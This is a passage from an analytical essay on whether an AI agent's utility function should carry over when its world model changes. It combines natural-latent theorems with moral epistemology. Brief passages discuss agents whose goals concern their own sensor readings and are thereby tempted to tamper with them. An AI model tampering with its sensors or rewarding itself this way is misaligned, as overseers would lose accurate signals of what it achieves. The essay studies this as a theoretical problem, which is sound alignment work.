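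The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a successor theory replaces species with a genetic variable U that explains the dependence, so that height and colour are independent once U is known. Suppose also that some value of U is compatible with both species. A plant with that value could have a tulip's height or a sunflower's colour, and because the two are independent, it would sometimes have both. But the table gives a short yellow plant a probability of zero, so U must determine the species. Wentworth also showed that the guarantee requires blocks of this kind. Without them, no single variable both explains the dependence and is determined by every other variable that explains it.

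The theorem assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities of the observations exactly. It applies most naturally to quantities that can be measured twice, such as the gravitational constant. If two separate sets of measurements always give the same number, a future theory that explains their agreement must contain that number in some form.

Wentworth's other theorem uses the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for building a model from a few known averages. The modeller chooses the most spread-out distribution that matches the averages, so that the model assumes nothing else. Suppose fog and late trains each occur on 20 per cent of days, and occur together on 10 per cent. One analyst records only how often they occur together, and another records only how often each occurs. Lower scores in the table mean better predictions.

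| Model | Averages it uses | Bits needed to encode a day |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst | Both: 10% | 1.90 |
| Second analyst | Fog: 20%. Late trains: 20% | 1.44 |
| Combined | All three | 1.36 |

The first model may still be worth keeping even though the second predicts better, because the second treats fog and trains as independent and predicts them together on only 4 per cent of days. Wentworth proved that in such cases either the better model already reproduces the worse one's averages, or a third model that combines the two predicts better than both.

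A maximum-entropy model has one adjustable weight for each average it uses, and the best weights are those that predict the data best. The second analyst's model is the combined model with the weight for joint occurrences fixed at zero. Letting that weight vary cannot make the best available prediction worse. If the combined model predicts best only when that weight is zero, the two models are the same, and the second model already gave the correct joint average.

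Wentworth conceded that the idea behind the mathematics is close to trivial. The averages have to be exactly right, and they are facts about the data that anyone can calculate, whatever their model. An agent that wants fewer foggy days with late trains can easily keep that goal when it changes models, but the theorem doesn't help an agent whose goal concerns something the data don't directly record.

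### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell turned the result about blocks into a general theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models may have quite different latent variables. For a change of world model, Alice can be the agent before the change and Bob the same agent afterward. The theorem uses three conditions on a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂:

- Agreement on observables: both models give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability. They may disagree about anything else.
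- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable, so the latent explains all the dependence between them.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Species is one in the garden example. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Then Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

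The "if" part follows from the reasoning about the short yellow plant. The "only if" part assumes that Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use. Bob may use any latent that explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂, including X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is what redundancy requires. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in how they label the same values.

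The two halves of the theorem need different assumptions. For Bob's latent to determine Alice's, hers only has to satisfy redundancy and his only has to satisfy mediation. For Alice's latent to determine Bob's, hers also has to satisfy mediation. A reader noted in the online discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper that otherwise hers could be a constant, which can be computed from anything. The first half helps an agent with values to translate, because the things it cares about need not explain all the dependence between its observations.

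### Coins, gases and noise

Exact natural latents are very rare. According to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), one per cent of noise is enough to eliminate one. In the garden, for example, if one plant in a hundred has the other species' colour, the table has no zeros and its blocks disappear, so no exact natural latent exists. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this fragility to two older definitions of common information, which usually disagree.

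A useful theorem therefore has to tolerate errors. Wentworth and Lorell measured redundancy errors by conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about one variable that remains after someone learns another. Conditional entropy is zero if the second variable determines the first, and one bit if the first is still as uncertain as a fair coin toss. Suppose each observation leaves at most r bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, and Bob's latent leaves m bits of dependence between the observations unexplained. Bob's latent then leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about Alice's. If the two observations have different redundancy errors, their sum replaces 2r.

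In the noisy garden, height still determines the species exactly, and colour leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. Any theory that fully explains the dependence between height and colour therefore leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the species.

Wentworth and Lorell worked through an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially regards every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The two batches are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. The majority side is usually the same in both batches unless the bias is very close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side. The general formula gives an upper bound of 0.12 bits on the uncertainty that remains about that side when the bias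 is known, and tracking the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The remaining uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is loose but useful.

Their gas example has no numbers, but we can add some. Suppose the latent variable is temperature and the observations are two separated samples from a container of helium at 300 kelvin. Someone who knew the speed of every atom in a sample could estimate the temperature with the following typical error.

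| Sample | Atoms | Error in the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| One atom | 1 | 245 K |
| A cubic micrometre | 2.4 × 10⁷ | 0.05 K |
| A cubic millimetre | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0000016 K |

Temperature is very nearly a natural latent between two cubic-millimetre samples. Either sample is enough to determine the temperature almost perfectly, and if the samples are not too close together, the chaotic motion of the atoms makes the samples almost independent in every other respect. Temperature is useless as a shared latent between two single atoms, because neither atom is enough to determine it. Whether a concept is natural therefore depends on how one divides the world into observations, and the theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on a division.

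This partly answers the worry about de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about two samples of gas, and contains variables that explain why the samples are alike, those variables determine the temperature. But the example treats the positions and speeds of atoms as the observations, and the quantum model describes those differently. To apply the theorem, the agent would need observations common to both models, such as thermometer readings or the light from the gas.

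### When the predictions only nearly agree

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. A successor theory rarely matches its predecessor's predictions exactly. For example, relativity's predictions for slow bodies differ slightly from Newton's.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that a small difference in predictions can produce a large difference in concepts. In its example, one agent is almost certain that a communication channel copies a million-bit message perfectly, while another is almost certain that the output is random and unrelated to the message. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The natural latent between input and output is the whole message for the first agent, but it is empty for the second, for whom the input and output share nothing.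 The concepts differ by a million bits, although the agents' predictions diverge by only about 50 bits and each latent satisfies the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit.

Some readers thought that a little evidence should be able to change an agent's concepts this much. A short scientific paper can give researchers strong evidence for one of two theories of the brain, and they may then describe the brain in completely different terms. This reply is sensible, but it still means that a little evidence can take away a concept the agent cared about.

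The example also differs from a change of physical theory because a single message would show which agent was right, whereas a predecessor and its successor both pass many tests in the old domain. But divergences add up over independent observations, so two theories that differ by a thousandth of a bit per observation differ by 50 bits after 50,000 observations. The post suggests several repairs, including a different measure of closeness and a special way of constructing the latents. With this construction, each latent implies nearly the same things about the observations for both agents, but the proven bound gets worse as the number of observations grows. In the discussion of their later paper, Wentworth and Lorell accepted that the problem remains, though a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs avoids it.

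Another difficulty is that observations may only partly reveal a latent. In an example from the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), the temperature of a room affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. Once you know about the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature from the goose pimples, and vice versa. Neither reveals the exact temperature, so redundancy fails. Both can reveal a coarser fact, whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog, provided that goose pimples appear in nearly the same range.

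The 2025 post offered a proof that such a coarser latent always exists, but one step was invalid. A year later Lorell obtained a new proof with the help of language models, and the proof checker Lean verified it. It shows that the coarser latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the original latent, and others soon reduced the factor to 96. If the original error is a thousandth of a bit, a factor of 1,771 allows an error of 1.8 bits, a bound too loose to be useful for a yes-or-no fact like fogging, while a factor of 96 allows about a tenth of a bit.

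### What carries over to a utility function

Suppose Alice's utility function depends only on a latent that satisfies redundancy exactly, and Bob's model meets the theorem's other conditions. Then some function g computes her latent from his. Using g as the bridge map, Bob can copy Alice's utilities and satisfy value correspondence exactly. Under these conditions, the shared predictions guarantee that g exists, but the theorem gives Bob no procedure for finding it.

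*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) explains why natural latents matter for human values. People care about things like friends and beautiful trees, which are variables in their own models of the world, and they did so long before anyone knew of quantum fields. To pursue those goals, an AI system needs to find the same variables in its own model. The post conjectures that everyday concepts consist of several natural latents in a more complicated arrangement, but this is a research programme rather than a theorem. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the broader hypothesis that many different minds will converge on the same concepts.

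Extreme utilities become a problem again when translation is only approximate. If Bob's latent leaves h bits of uncertainty about Alice's, his best guess about hers is wrong at most h/2 of the time, so 0.12 bits means at most 6 per cent. That is tolerable if a mistake does little harm. But entropy doesn't reflect how harmful each mistake is, and a rare mistake can be disastrous for an agent that cares a great deal about the rare case.

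The guarantee is also puzzling. By redundancy, X₁ alone determines Alice's latent, and Bob's model predicts X₁ just as hers did. Bob could therefore ignore his own latents and calculate the utility directly from the predicted observation, such as a thermometer reading. The agent's goal would then be about its own senses, and de Blanc rejected such goals because they encourage tampering.

The theorem helps by letting the agent attach its utility to a hidden cause instead. If someone holds ice against one of two thermometers, the readings diverge, but the energy of the air in the room hardly changes. An agent that values the hidden cause has no reason to tamper. But the theorem does not ensure that the agent will choose such a cause. Bob may use any latent that explains the dependence between the readings, including the first reading itself. A reader of the 2024 post raised a similar worry,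 that the approach could lead to deception of the agent's own sensors if not used carefully.

Tampering, like any other new situation, takes the agent outside the conditions under which the two models agreed, and g has no guarantee there. Alice wants sunflowers, and in her garden every tall yellow plant is one. If Bob finds a silk sunflower two metres tall, or a living hybrid of medium height, the agreed probabilities don't determine whether it counts as a sunflower. For the same reason, a theorem about slow objects doesn't determine whether to use rest mass or relativistic mass for fast ones.

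Another reader of Wentworth and Lorell's paper pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors cannot determine. Someone may want a friend who has moved away for good to be happy, or hope that a stranger who died centuries ago did not suffer. Two models may agree about every available observation and still disagree about whether the friend is happy or the stranger suffered, and Bob's model need not contain a variable for either.

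Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the fact that concepts change as inquiry goes on. Astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet, and ancient Greeks merged the morning star and the evening star into one object. In Hu's theory, concepts compete for each new piece of experience, which goes to the concept that can describe it most briefly. This theory seems to describe the development of scientific vocabulary better than a fixed set of shared latents does. But while brevity gives a reason to classify Pluto one way or the other, someone who cared about the planets would still have to decide whether to care about Pluto.

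### Predictions, policies and moral verdicts

When Wentworth published the maximum-entropy theorem, a commenter asked how far "normality" extends. Some people apply the slogan to practical conclusions as well as predictions. They hold, for example, that even if quantum mechanics describes many worlds, it must still make sense to worry about death and to prevent suffering. The commenter doubted that any such conclusion followed from the proof.

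Wentworth separated two claims. The first is that if Y was the best way to achieve X under the old model, it should still be the best way under the new one. He thought a theorem roughly like this was possible, as long as the old model can describe both the goal and the available actions. The second is that if X was morally right before, it is still right. He said that whether this follows depends on one's assumptions about morality, and he preferred to ask what he wanted the world to be like.

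The commenter objected to the first claim, arguing that new theories nearly always change some policies. Relativity, for example, changed how engineers design satellites. On this view, the slogan is useful mainly as a warning that a theory probably has something wrong with it if it seems to recommend paralysis or fanaticism.

Wentworth then restated his claim in terms of experience. If people have tried two policies, and one did better by some measure of success, the new model must also imply that it did better. Where the new model leads to a different recommendation, the difference should come from something the old model predicted badly. This is convincing for satellites, because Newtonian physics gets the rate of their clocks wrong.

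But the restated claim assumes a fixed measure of success. The agent that has to choose between rest mass and relativistic mass may change its policy without correcting any prediction about the objects on offer, because its measure of success has become unclear. Similarly, an agent that stops caring about warmth will heat fewer rooms, even if its old model predicted the temperature of every room correctly.

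The commenter also asked what counts as data. Some people insist that a theory must account for "this is a table, and not a simulated table." Wentworth said he mostly ignored them because their objection made no difference to building models or machines. The commenter replied that everyone has to draw the line somewhere, and that many disputes about consciousness are about where to draw it. The choice affects the guarantee. If "my friend is in pain" is one of the observations on which the two models must agree, both models already include pain. But if only the friend's words and movements count as observations, a successor could predict them all without any variable for how the friend feels.

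## What could play the part of evidence for values

W. V. O. Quine's *On the Nature of Moral Values* (1978) begins with a dog that ignores a turnip behind a tree, either because it doesn't know the turnip is there or because it doesn't want one. Its owner can correct the dog's ignorance by leading it round the tree, but nothing it sees there will show it that it ought to want a turnip.

A new theory of gravity that gets the planets' orbits wrong conflicts with observations. When an agent stops preferring warm rooms, its values have changed, but we don't yet have a comparable reason to call the new ones wrong. Justifying value correspondence the way physicists justify agreement between theories would require observations that don't depend on the utility function and could show it to be wrong.

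### Quine and Harman on moral observation

Quine thought that people are born liking some experiences and disliking others, and that they learn the rest of their values. A child who finds that sharing toys brings praise may start to value sharing as a means to praise and end up valuing it for itself. Quine called this process the "transmutation of means into ends" (quoted in Alican 2021, *Quine on Ethics*). Families and societies train children differently, so people grow up with different moral values.

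When people disagree about morality, Quine wrote, "one regrets the methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". A scientific theory predicts observable events, and whether those events occur does not depend on the theory. A moral code also concerns something observable, namely how people act, but we can judge their acts only by moral standards, so observing them does not test the code independently. Quine concluded that science can claim some correspondence with the facts, while ethics has only coherence, the fit of its judgments with one another.

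Commentators disagree about whether Quine thought moral statements can be true. Feleppa (2001), in *Quine, Davidson, and the Naturalization of Metaethics*, finds that he seems committed to both answers, while Alican argues that he was committed to neither. Quine's complaint about testing does not depend on the answer.

Quine later explained the difference using observation sentences, such as "It's raining" or "That's a rabbit". Speakers of a language who witness the same thing all agree on the spot whether to accept such a sentence. Quine denied that "That's outrageous" would be an observation sentence even if everyone who saw a man steal a wreath accepted it, because people also call acts outrageous on the basis of information that other witnesses lack. For example, handing over an envelope may outrage only those witnesses who know that it contains a bribe.

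Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, agreed that ethics lacks a test that science has, but gave a different reason. He began by describing how people do test moral principles. His example was the principle that one should always save five people rather than one. A doctor who can save either five accident victims or a sixth, more badly injured one should save the five, which supports the principle. In a second case, five patients each need a different organ, and the doctor could save them by cutting up a healthy person who has come in for routine tests. Under the principle, the doctor should do so, and nearly everyone concludes that the principle is wrong.

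One way to test a moral principle is to compare it with people's feelings about imagined cases. Physicists do thought experiments too, but they can also run real ones. Harman asked whether anyone can test a moral principle "out in the world".

Harman thought that all observations depend on theory, so he did not object to moral observations on that ground. Someone who turns a corner and sees children set fire to a cat can see that this is wrong without inferring it, though only because they already have moral views. They also need a good deal of knowledge to see that something is a child, a cat or a fire.

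According to Harman, the difference lies in what explains the observation. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which passing particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." That thought is evidence for a theory about protons only because a real proton helps explain why the physicist had it. If the physicist's training explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of one.

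Suppose someone sees children set a cat on fire and thinks they are acting wrongly. To explain that judgment, we may need to mention what the children did and the observer's moral sensibility, but we don't seem to need to assume that the act really is wrong. Harman concluded that the judgment is evidence about the observer, not about moral facts.

Gilbert Harman considered whether ethics might be more like mathematics. Nobody can perceive the number 12, but physicists rely on mathematics when they explain what they observe, which gives mathematics some indirect support. They never seem to rely on moral principles in this way.

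Harman left open the possibility that moral claims have a basis. Claims about the average American don't explain any observation of a particular American, yet researchers can find evidence for them by studying individuals. Moral facts might similarly reduce to facts that do explain observations. That would require something like a bridge law between moral terms and other terms, which would itself need to be justified.

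### Feelings, results and moral explanations

Morton White, a colleague of Quine's at Harvard, thought that feelings could provide the missing test. *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism* (Sinclair, 2011) describes White's main example. A woman who has ended a pregnancy believes that taking a human life is wrong and that a fetus is a human being. These beliefs imply that she did wrong, but she does not feel that she did. White compared her with a scientist who expects litmus paper to turn red and sees it turn green. The scientist has to give up one of the beliefs behind the prediction or reject the observation. The woman can likewise give up her principle or her description of what she did, or decide that her feeling is mistaken.

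Quine replied that sensations depend reliably on what is in front of people, while emotions also depend on information that not everyone shares. White answered that this difference is a matter of degree, because scientists measuring wavelengths also say "That's green" on the basis of instrument readings that other people don't have.

Sinclair thinks White was partly right. In his later work, Quine accepted that every observation sentence depends on theory to some extent, so he could not reject moral ones for that reason alone. Sinclair suggests that "That's bad" could be an observation sentence, because a child can learn much of its use by witnessing acts that adults call bad. But by White's own account, a feeling of obligation comes at the end of a chain of beliefs and principles. Such feelings can support a moral view by fitting with other judgments, but they can't serve as a starting point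 as sensations do.

Sinclair's proposal answers Quine better than it answers Harman. Children who learn "bad" from the same adults will agree about many acts, but their shared training is enough to explain the agreement.

According to Oyedola and Oyedola (2012), in *On Gibson's Defence of Quinean Ethics*, Owen Flanagan argued that practice can do for ethics what observation does for science, because people can see how well a way of life works. If a community lives by a code of revenge and finds that everyone is poorer and more frightened, that seems to count against the code.

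Roger Gibson replied that it does so only because people want to be safe and prosperous. The results show that revenge is a bad means to those ends, but they don't test the ends. Oyedola and Oyedola find this reply convincing, but they deny that it makes ethics inferior to science, because the two have different goals and methods. That may be a good defence of ethics, but it doesn't provide a way to test the ends.

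Nicholas Sturgeon challenged Harman's claim that moral facts explain nothing. His test, as explained in MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes for *24.231 Ethics*, is that if a fact is irrelevant to why something happened, the thing would have happened even without it. Sturgeon applied this test to three cases.

| What happened | The moral fact | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler ordered the extermination of the Jews | Hitler was morally depraved | He would have had a different character and would not have given the order |
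| The American anti-slavery movement grew | Slavery was as bad as it was | Enslaved people would have suffered less, and the movement would probably have grown more slowly |
| An observer judged that the children were acting wrongly | The children were acting wrongly | They would not have been torturing a cat, and the observer would probably not have condemned them |

Sturgeon assumed here that an act cannot become right unless something else about it changes too. Harman could instead ask us to suppose that the act is not wrong while the children, the cat and the fire stay exactly the same. The observer would still condemn it, so its wrongness seems irrelevant. Sturgeon replied that this supposes the observer's moral assumptions to be wildly mistaken. A physicist with equally mistaken assumptions would also go on seeing "protons" where there were none, so physical facts would fail this version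 of the test too.

The parallel is weaker than Sturgeon suggests. If physicists are badly wrong about protons, other experiments will probably conflict with their view, for example when particle tracks bend the wrong way in a magnetic field. It is hard to say what further observation would conflict with the view of people who are badly wrong about cruelty.

Another objection is that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain what he did, whether or not we judge him depraved. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) reports Sturgeon's answer that having those beliefs and desires made Hitler depraved. But then the beliefs and desires alone may explain his actions. Neil Sinclair argues that expressivists, who think that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts, can also accept moral explanations. If so, such explanations do not show that there are moral facts of the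 kind Sturgeon had in mind.

### From moral codes to one agent's preferences

These arguments are about moral codes, which people often regard as true or false. Some of the arguments apply differently to a utility function, because it makes no claim that could be true or false.

Harman's argument changes the most when the question is what an agent values. He held that a moral judgment is evidence only about the person who makes it, and here evidence about the agent is what we want. If an agent switches on the heater whenever a room drops below 20 degrees, its wanting the room at 20 explains this much as a proton explains a vapour trail. Sturgeon's argument is not needed, because this explanation holds whether or not warmth is really valuable.

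Quine's demand for agreement among all speakers also matters less, because one agent's preferences need not match anyone else's. But his main complaint still applies, because an agent that asks whether its new preferences are the right ones can judge them only by its preferences.

Gibson's reply to Flanagan applies unchanged to Dai's coin-collecting robot. Suppose the robot discovers that shops no longer accept coins. This gives it a reason to stop collecting if it wanted coins in order to spend them, but makes no difference if it wanted them for their own sake.

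In one respect, moral codes are easier to test than utility functions. Müller (2020), in *Neopragmatist epistemology for ethics and the sciences*, imagines someone who believes that the gardener is morally faultless and that killing a human being is always wrong. Together these beliefs imply that the gardener has not killed the cook. If the believer sees the gardener kill the cook, they have to give up one of the two beliefs. A utility function doesn't imply facts of this kind, but combined with the agent's beliefs, it implies what the agent will choose. If the agent chooses something else, we learn only that this was not its utility function, or that it chose badly.

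What the agent valued is therefore a separate question from whether it has a reason to go on valuing it. Ordinary observation can answer the first question. A box of stamps in the attic is good evidence that its owner loved stamps as a child, but it doesn't give the owner a reason to buy more.

### Four candidate anchors

An anchor for values should not depend on the old world model, or the agent may lose it along with the model. It should be able to show that a new utility function is wrong. To help the agent choose an extension, it also has to apply to cases outside the old domain. In astronomy, the recorded positions of the planets meet the first two conditions, and astronomers can meet the third by making new observations. The table compares four possible anchors for values.

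| Candidate | Independent of the old model? | Able to show a new function wrong? | Applies outside the old domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices | Only as physical movements | Only as a description of the old preferences | No |
| Felt responses | Partly | Yes, unless the agent dismisses the feeling | Sometimes, but unreliably |
| Considered judgments | Partly | Yes, unless the agent revises the judgment | Yes, but often with several answers |
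| Endorsement by the later agent | Largely | Rarely | Yes |

An agent's past choices could serve as evidence for its values, because a record of what it did survives any change of model. If a robot's arm moved a disc into a jar, physicists can describe that movement in whatever terms they like. But we can infer a preference from the movement only if we know what the robot thought it was doing.

This is the problem of Quine's dog again. A walker who leaves the umbrella at home may not much mind getting wet, or may think rain is unlikely. Even the walker who took the umbrella when the chance of rain was 0.6 would leave it if they thought the chance was 0.4, because the expected utility of leaving it would rise from 4 to 6, above the 5 for taking it. To tell which explanation is right, we have to know what the walker believed about the rain. An agent with an outdated model held such beliefs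 in that model's terms.

Past choices can show that a new function fails to preserve the old preferences. If an agent always cooled its rooms from 30 degrees to 20, a function that ranks 30 above 20 does not describe what it wanted. But that doesn't show that wanting 20 was better. Past choices also can't settle new cases. An agent that has only chosen between slow objects would have made practically the same choices whether it valued rest mass or relativistic mass.

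Felt responses could serve as evidence for values because they can outlast a theory. People still enjoyed the warmth of a fire after physicists gave up the caloric theory of heat. But many feelings depend on beliefs, as Sinclair pointed out in objecting to White. Grief ends when the mourner learns that the report of a death was false, and a new world model could remove a feeling in the same way.

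When a feeling does survive, it can conflict with a new utility function, which gives the agent some reason to reconsider. Müller's example is a pacifist who believes that every violent conflict has a peaceful solution. Her despair may eventually be a sign that this outlook is no longer adequate for dealing with reality. But the agent can also decide that the feeling is mistaken, as White allowed.

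Feelings become less reliable outside the conditions in which they developed. Philosophers compare two ways of stopping a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill several people. One can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, or push a large person off a footbridge into its path. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, experiments found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Peter Singer's explanation is that people have been able to kill by pushing throughout human evolution, but have been able to divert trolleys only for a century or two. He thought that difference had no moral importance. If he is right, a weak feeling about a new case may just mean that our ancestors never faced one like it.

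De Blanc's temperature-controlling agent has no feelings at all, so this anchor is not available to it.

**Considered judgments.** In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed a method that starts from considered judgments rather than raw feelings. These are the judgments people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. People then look for principles that fit these judgments, and revise both in light of each other and of all the relevant arguments until everything agrees. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

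An agent could use this method on its utility function. It might start from the judgment that a warm room is better than a freezing one, add what it now knows about molecules, and look for a utility function that fits both. The judgment is partly independent of the old caloric model, since people can agree that a room is warm while disagreeing about what warmth is. Someone who judged that caloric itself was good would be worse off, because that judgment depends on the old model.

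Catherine Elgin, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that people's initial commitments have to support the result, because otherwise people could make their views agree by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. Norman Daniels added that the theories people use to support a principle should not rest on the same judgments as the principle. Suppose an agent that judges warm rooms to be good decides to value molecular motion because its theory identifies warmth with that motion. The theory adds support to the original judgment if the agent accepted the theory because of experiments on heat, but not if it did so only because warm rooms seemed good and it was looking for something good to identify warmth with.

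A firm judgment can count against a new utility function. But Rawls called even the firmest convictions "provisional fixed points", which the agent may revise. Michael DePaul describes people who undergo a moral conversion, for example to the outlook of Marx or Nietzsche, and reject much of what they used to believe. Elgin would give the old judgments some priority, while DePaul would give them none. If DePaul is right, an agent could follow the method correctly and still drop all its old preferences.

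Astronomers have much less freedom to discard evidence. They can reject a planet's recorded position if they suspect a faulty telescope, but that doesn't change where the planet will be when they look again the next night.

Reflective equilibrium applies to new cases, because a principle that fits familiar judgments may extend to unfamiliar ones, and people can form new judgments. But the same person may reach a different equilibrium by considering things in a different order. One study found that the order and wording of cases influenced even professional philosophers, and that neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect.

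Richard Brandt objected to the method of reflective equilibrium that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be fiction. For example, someone might begin with a confident judgment that killing at random is a duty. T. M. Scanlon has replied that following the method carefully doesn't guarantee justified results, and that we still have to examine where someone started and how they revised their views. This is a sensible defence of the method as a way of thinking, but it also implies that agreement between judgments and principles cannot play the part that observations play in physics.

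**Endorsement by the later agent.** The agent could adopt a new utility function, use it for a while, and then ask whether the change was good. By then it would know the new model well and have experience of cases the old model did not cover.

An agent asked whether it is glad to have its values would answer using the utility function it now has. An agent that has come to want only paperclips will be glad that it wants paperclips, and Yudkowsky's indifferent and rescuing agents would each be content with their own values. Nearly every utility function would pass this test, so the agent can't use it to choose which one to adopt. Letting the agent try several functions and pick its favourite doesn't help, since it would have to use one of them to pick.

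An agent that changes only some of its values can regret the change. Someone who stops caring about money may later find that they depend on their relatives, and regret the change because they still value independence. They discover the mistake through a value they kept, so an agent that changed all its values at once could not discover a mistake this way.

An artificial agent that works for someone can also check its values against that person's judgment. If Dai's robot starts bringing home bottle caps, its owner can tell it that these are not what it was supposed to collect. The owner is independent of the robot's model and can judge new cases as they arise. This may be enough for the robot, but the owner's preferences then need something to be checked against, and the only candidates are the four above.

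### Three reasons to keep the old values

Without an anchor, an agent may still have grounds for value correspondence, but they depend on what it takes value to be.

Realists think some things are valuable regardless of how anyone feels about them. On this view, the argument from physics applies almost unchanged. If the old and new utility functions are both close to the true values throughout the old domain, they must also be close to each other there.

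The argument needs evidence that the old utilities were accurate, and the old model's successful predictions don't provide it. A slaveholder's world model might have predicted the cotton harvest well. If his utility function gave no weight to the suffering of the people who picked the cotton, a successor that agreed with that function would preserve a terrible mistake. Some realists, such as David Brink, believe that reflective equilibrium can provide evidence of moral truth. They could use it to find out which old utilities to keep, but the requirement would then cover only those utilities and not the whole old domain.

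One advantage of realism is that if every outcome has a true value, those values also determine which extension is right outside the old domain, though the agent may be unable to find out which one that is.

Subjectivists think that what is valuable for an agent depends on its attitudes. On this view, an agent has a strong reason, before its model changes, to care about its successor's values. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 10 to each day the room is at 20 degrees and 0 to any other day. A successor that shares this preference would keep the room at 20 on nine days out of ten, while an indifferent one would leave it at 20 on two days out of ten, by chance. The agent expects an average utility of 9 a day from the first and 2 from the second, so it should try to produce the first. To make this comparison, it already needs a bridge map that identifies rooms at 20 degrees in the new model.

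An indifferent successor has no such reason after the change, because its attitudes are different. On this view, the requirement applies to an agent deciding what to become, but gives no grounds for criticizing one that has already changed.

Harman describes a related position, which he calls moderate nihilism. It holds that there are no moral facts, and that we use moral judgments to express feelings or tell people what to do. On this view, moral judgments can no more be expected to explain observations than "Alas!" or "Close the door!" can. Someone who held it would not be troubled by the lack of evidence for values, since they would not think preferences need evidence.

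**Coherentists** think that values are justified by how well they fit together. In *A Coherence Theory of Truth in Ethics*, Dorsey (2006) develops Quine's remark about coherence into a theory of what makes ethical claims true, and argues that this theory does not make moral inquiry absurd. A coherentist can point out that an agent's preference for warm rooms connects to its other values, such as concern for guests and a dislike of illness, so dropping only that preference would make its values fit together less well.

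Coherence protects some old preferences much better than others. A preference for exactly 20 degrees over 20.5 may have no connection with anything else the agent cares about, so dropping it would barely reduce coherence. If the agent drops a preference that is connected to its concern for guests and its dislike of illness, it can restore coherence by dropping those as well.

### Is it only a difference of degree?

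Scientists also care about coherence, so one might reply that science and values differ here only in degree. Hartmann considered three explanations for why new theories so often correspond to old ones. The first is that successive theories come closer to the truth, but he thought the history of science contains too many breaks for that. The second is that scientists learn an established tradition, and starting from scratch would mean fewer publications and perhaps the end of their careers. Hartmann saw some truth in this social explanation, but preferred the third, that correspondence produces a more coherent body of beliefs. He called this a plausible hypothesis that he and his colleague Luc Bovens had not yet modelled. Van Basshuysen (2014), in *Nagelian Reduction and Coherence*, similarly treats greater coherence as one of the goals of reducing one theory to another.

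Müller goes further and argues that science and ethics differ only in degree. When one result seems to violate the conservation of energy, physicists look for a form of energy they had overlooked instead of abandoning the principle. They also prefer beautiful theories, which he thinks is no more objective than relying on emotions in ethics. Quine himself acknowledged that economics, sociology and history often lack observational tests but still help us understand things.

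This reply is right that observation alone never decides which theory to accept, but coherence would be a poor substitute, partly because philosophers disagree about how to measure coherence. In an example from van Basshuysen, a detective has ten murder suspects. Five had a motive, five are Francophiles, and only one suspect is in both groups. One witness reports that the killer had a motive, and another that the killer is a Francophile. A third then reports that the victim had an affair with the killer's wife. The victim had affairs with the wives of all nine suspects who are in at least one of the groups.

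The third report fits both of the others, so it should make the story slightly more coherent. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the reports are true by what that probability would be if they were independent. Adding the third report raises this measure from 0.1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4 to 0.1/(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.44. Bovens and Hartmann's measure falls from 0.62 to 0.41 if the witnesses are moderately reliable. An agent that wanted to make its values as coherent as possible would first have to choose a measure.

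On Hartmann's account, coherence explains scientific revolutions as well as continuity, since scientists sometimes have to break with an old theory to reach a more coherent set of beliefs. An agent that relied on coherence should likewise expect to give up some old preferences.

Hartmann quotes the philosopher Peter Kosso's warning that there is no obvious reason to think coherence "will secure any anchor to reality", and replies that perhaps we can't achieve more than the most coherent account of nature. But in science, that account has to include observations that scientists cannot choose. Mercury's orbit, for example, did not fit Newton's theory of gravity, however much scientists might have liked to keep the theory.

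Müller accepts that observation matters more in science than in ethics. It still matters a little for a moral code, as it does to someone who thought the gardener was faultless. For a single agent's utility function, observations can show what the agent used to want and how to achieve it, but they give the agent no reason to change what it wants for its own sake. The difference from science, which is one of degree for a moral code, therefore becomes one of kind for a utility function.
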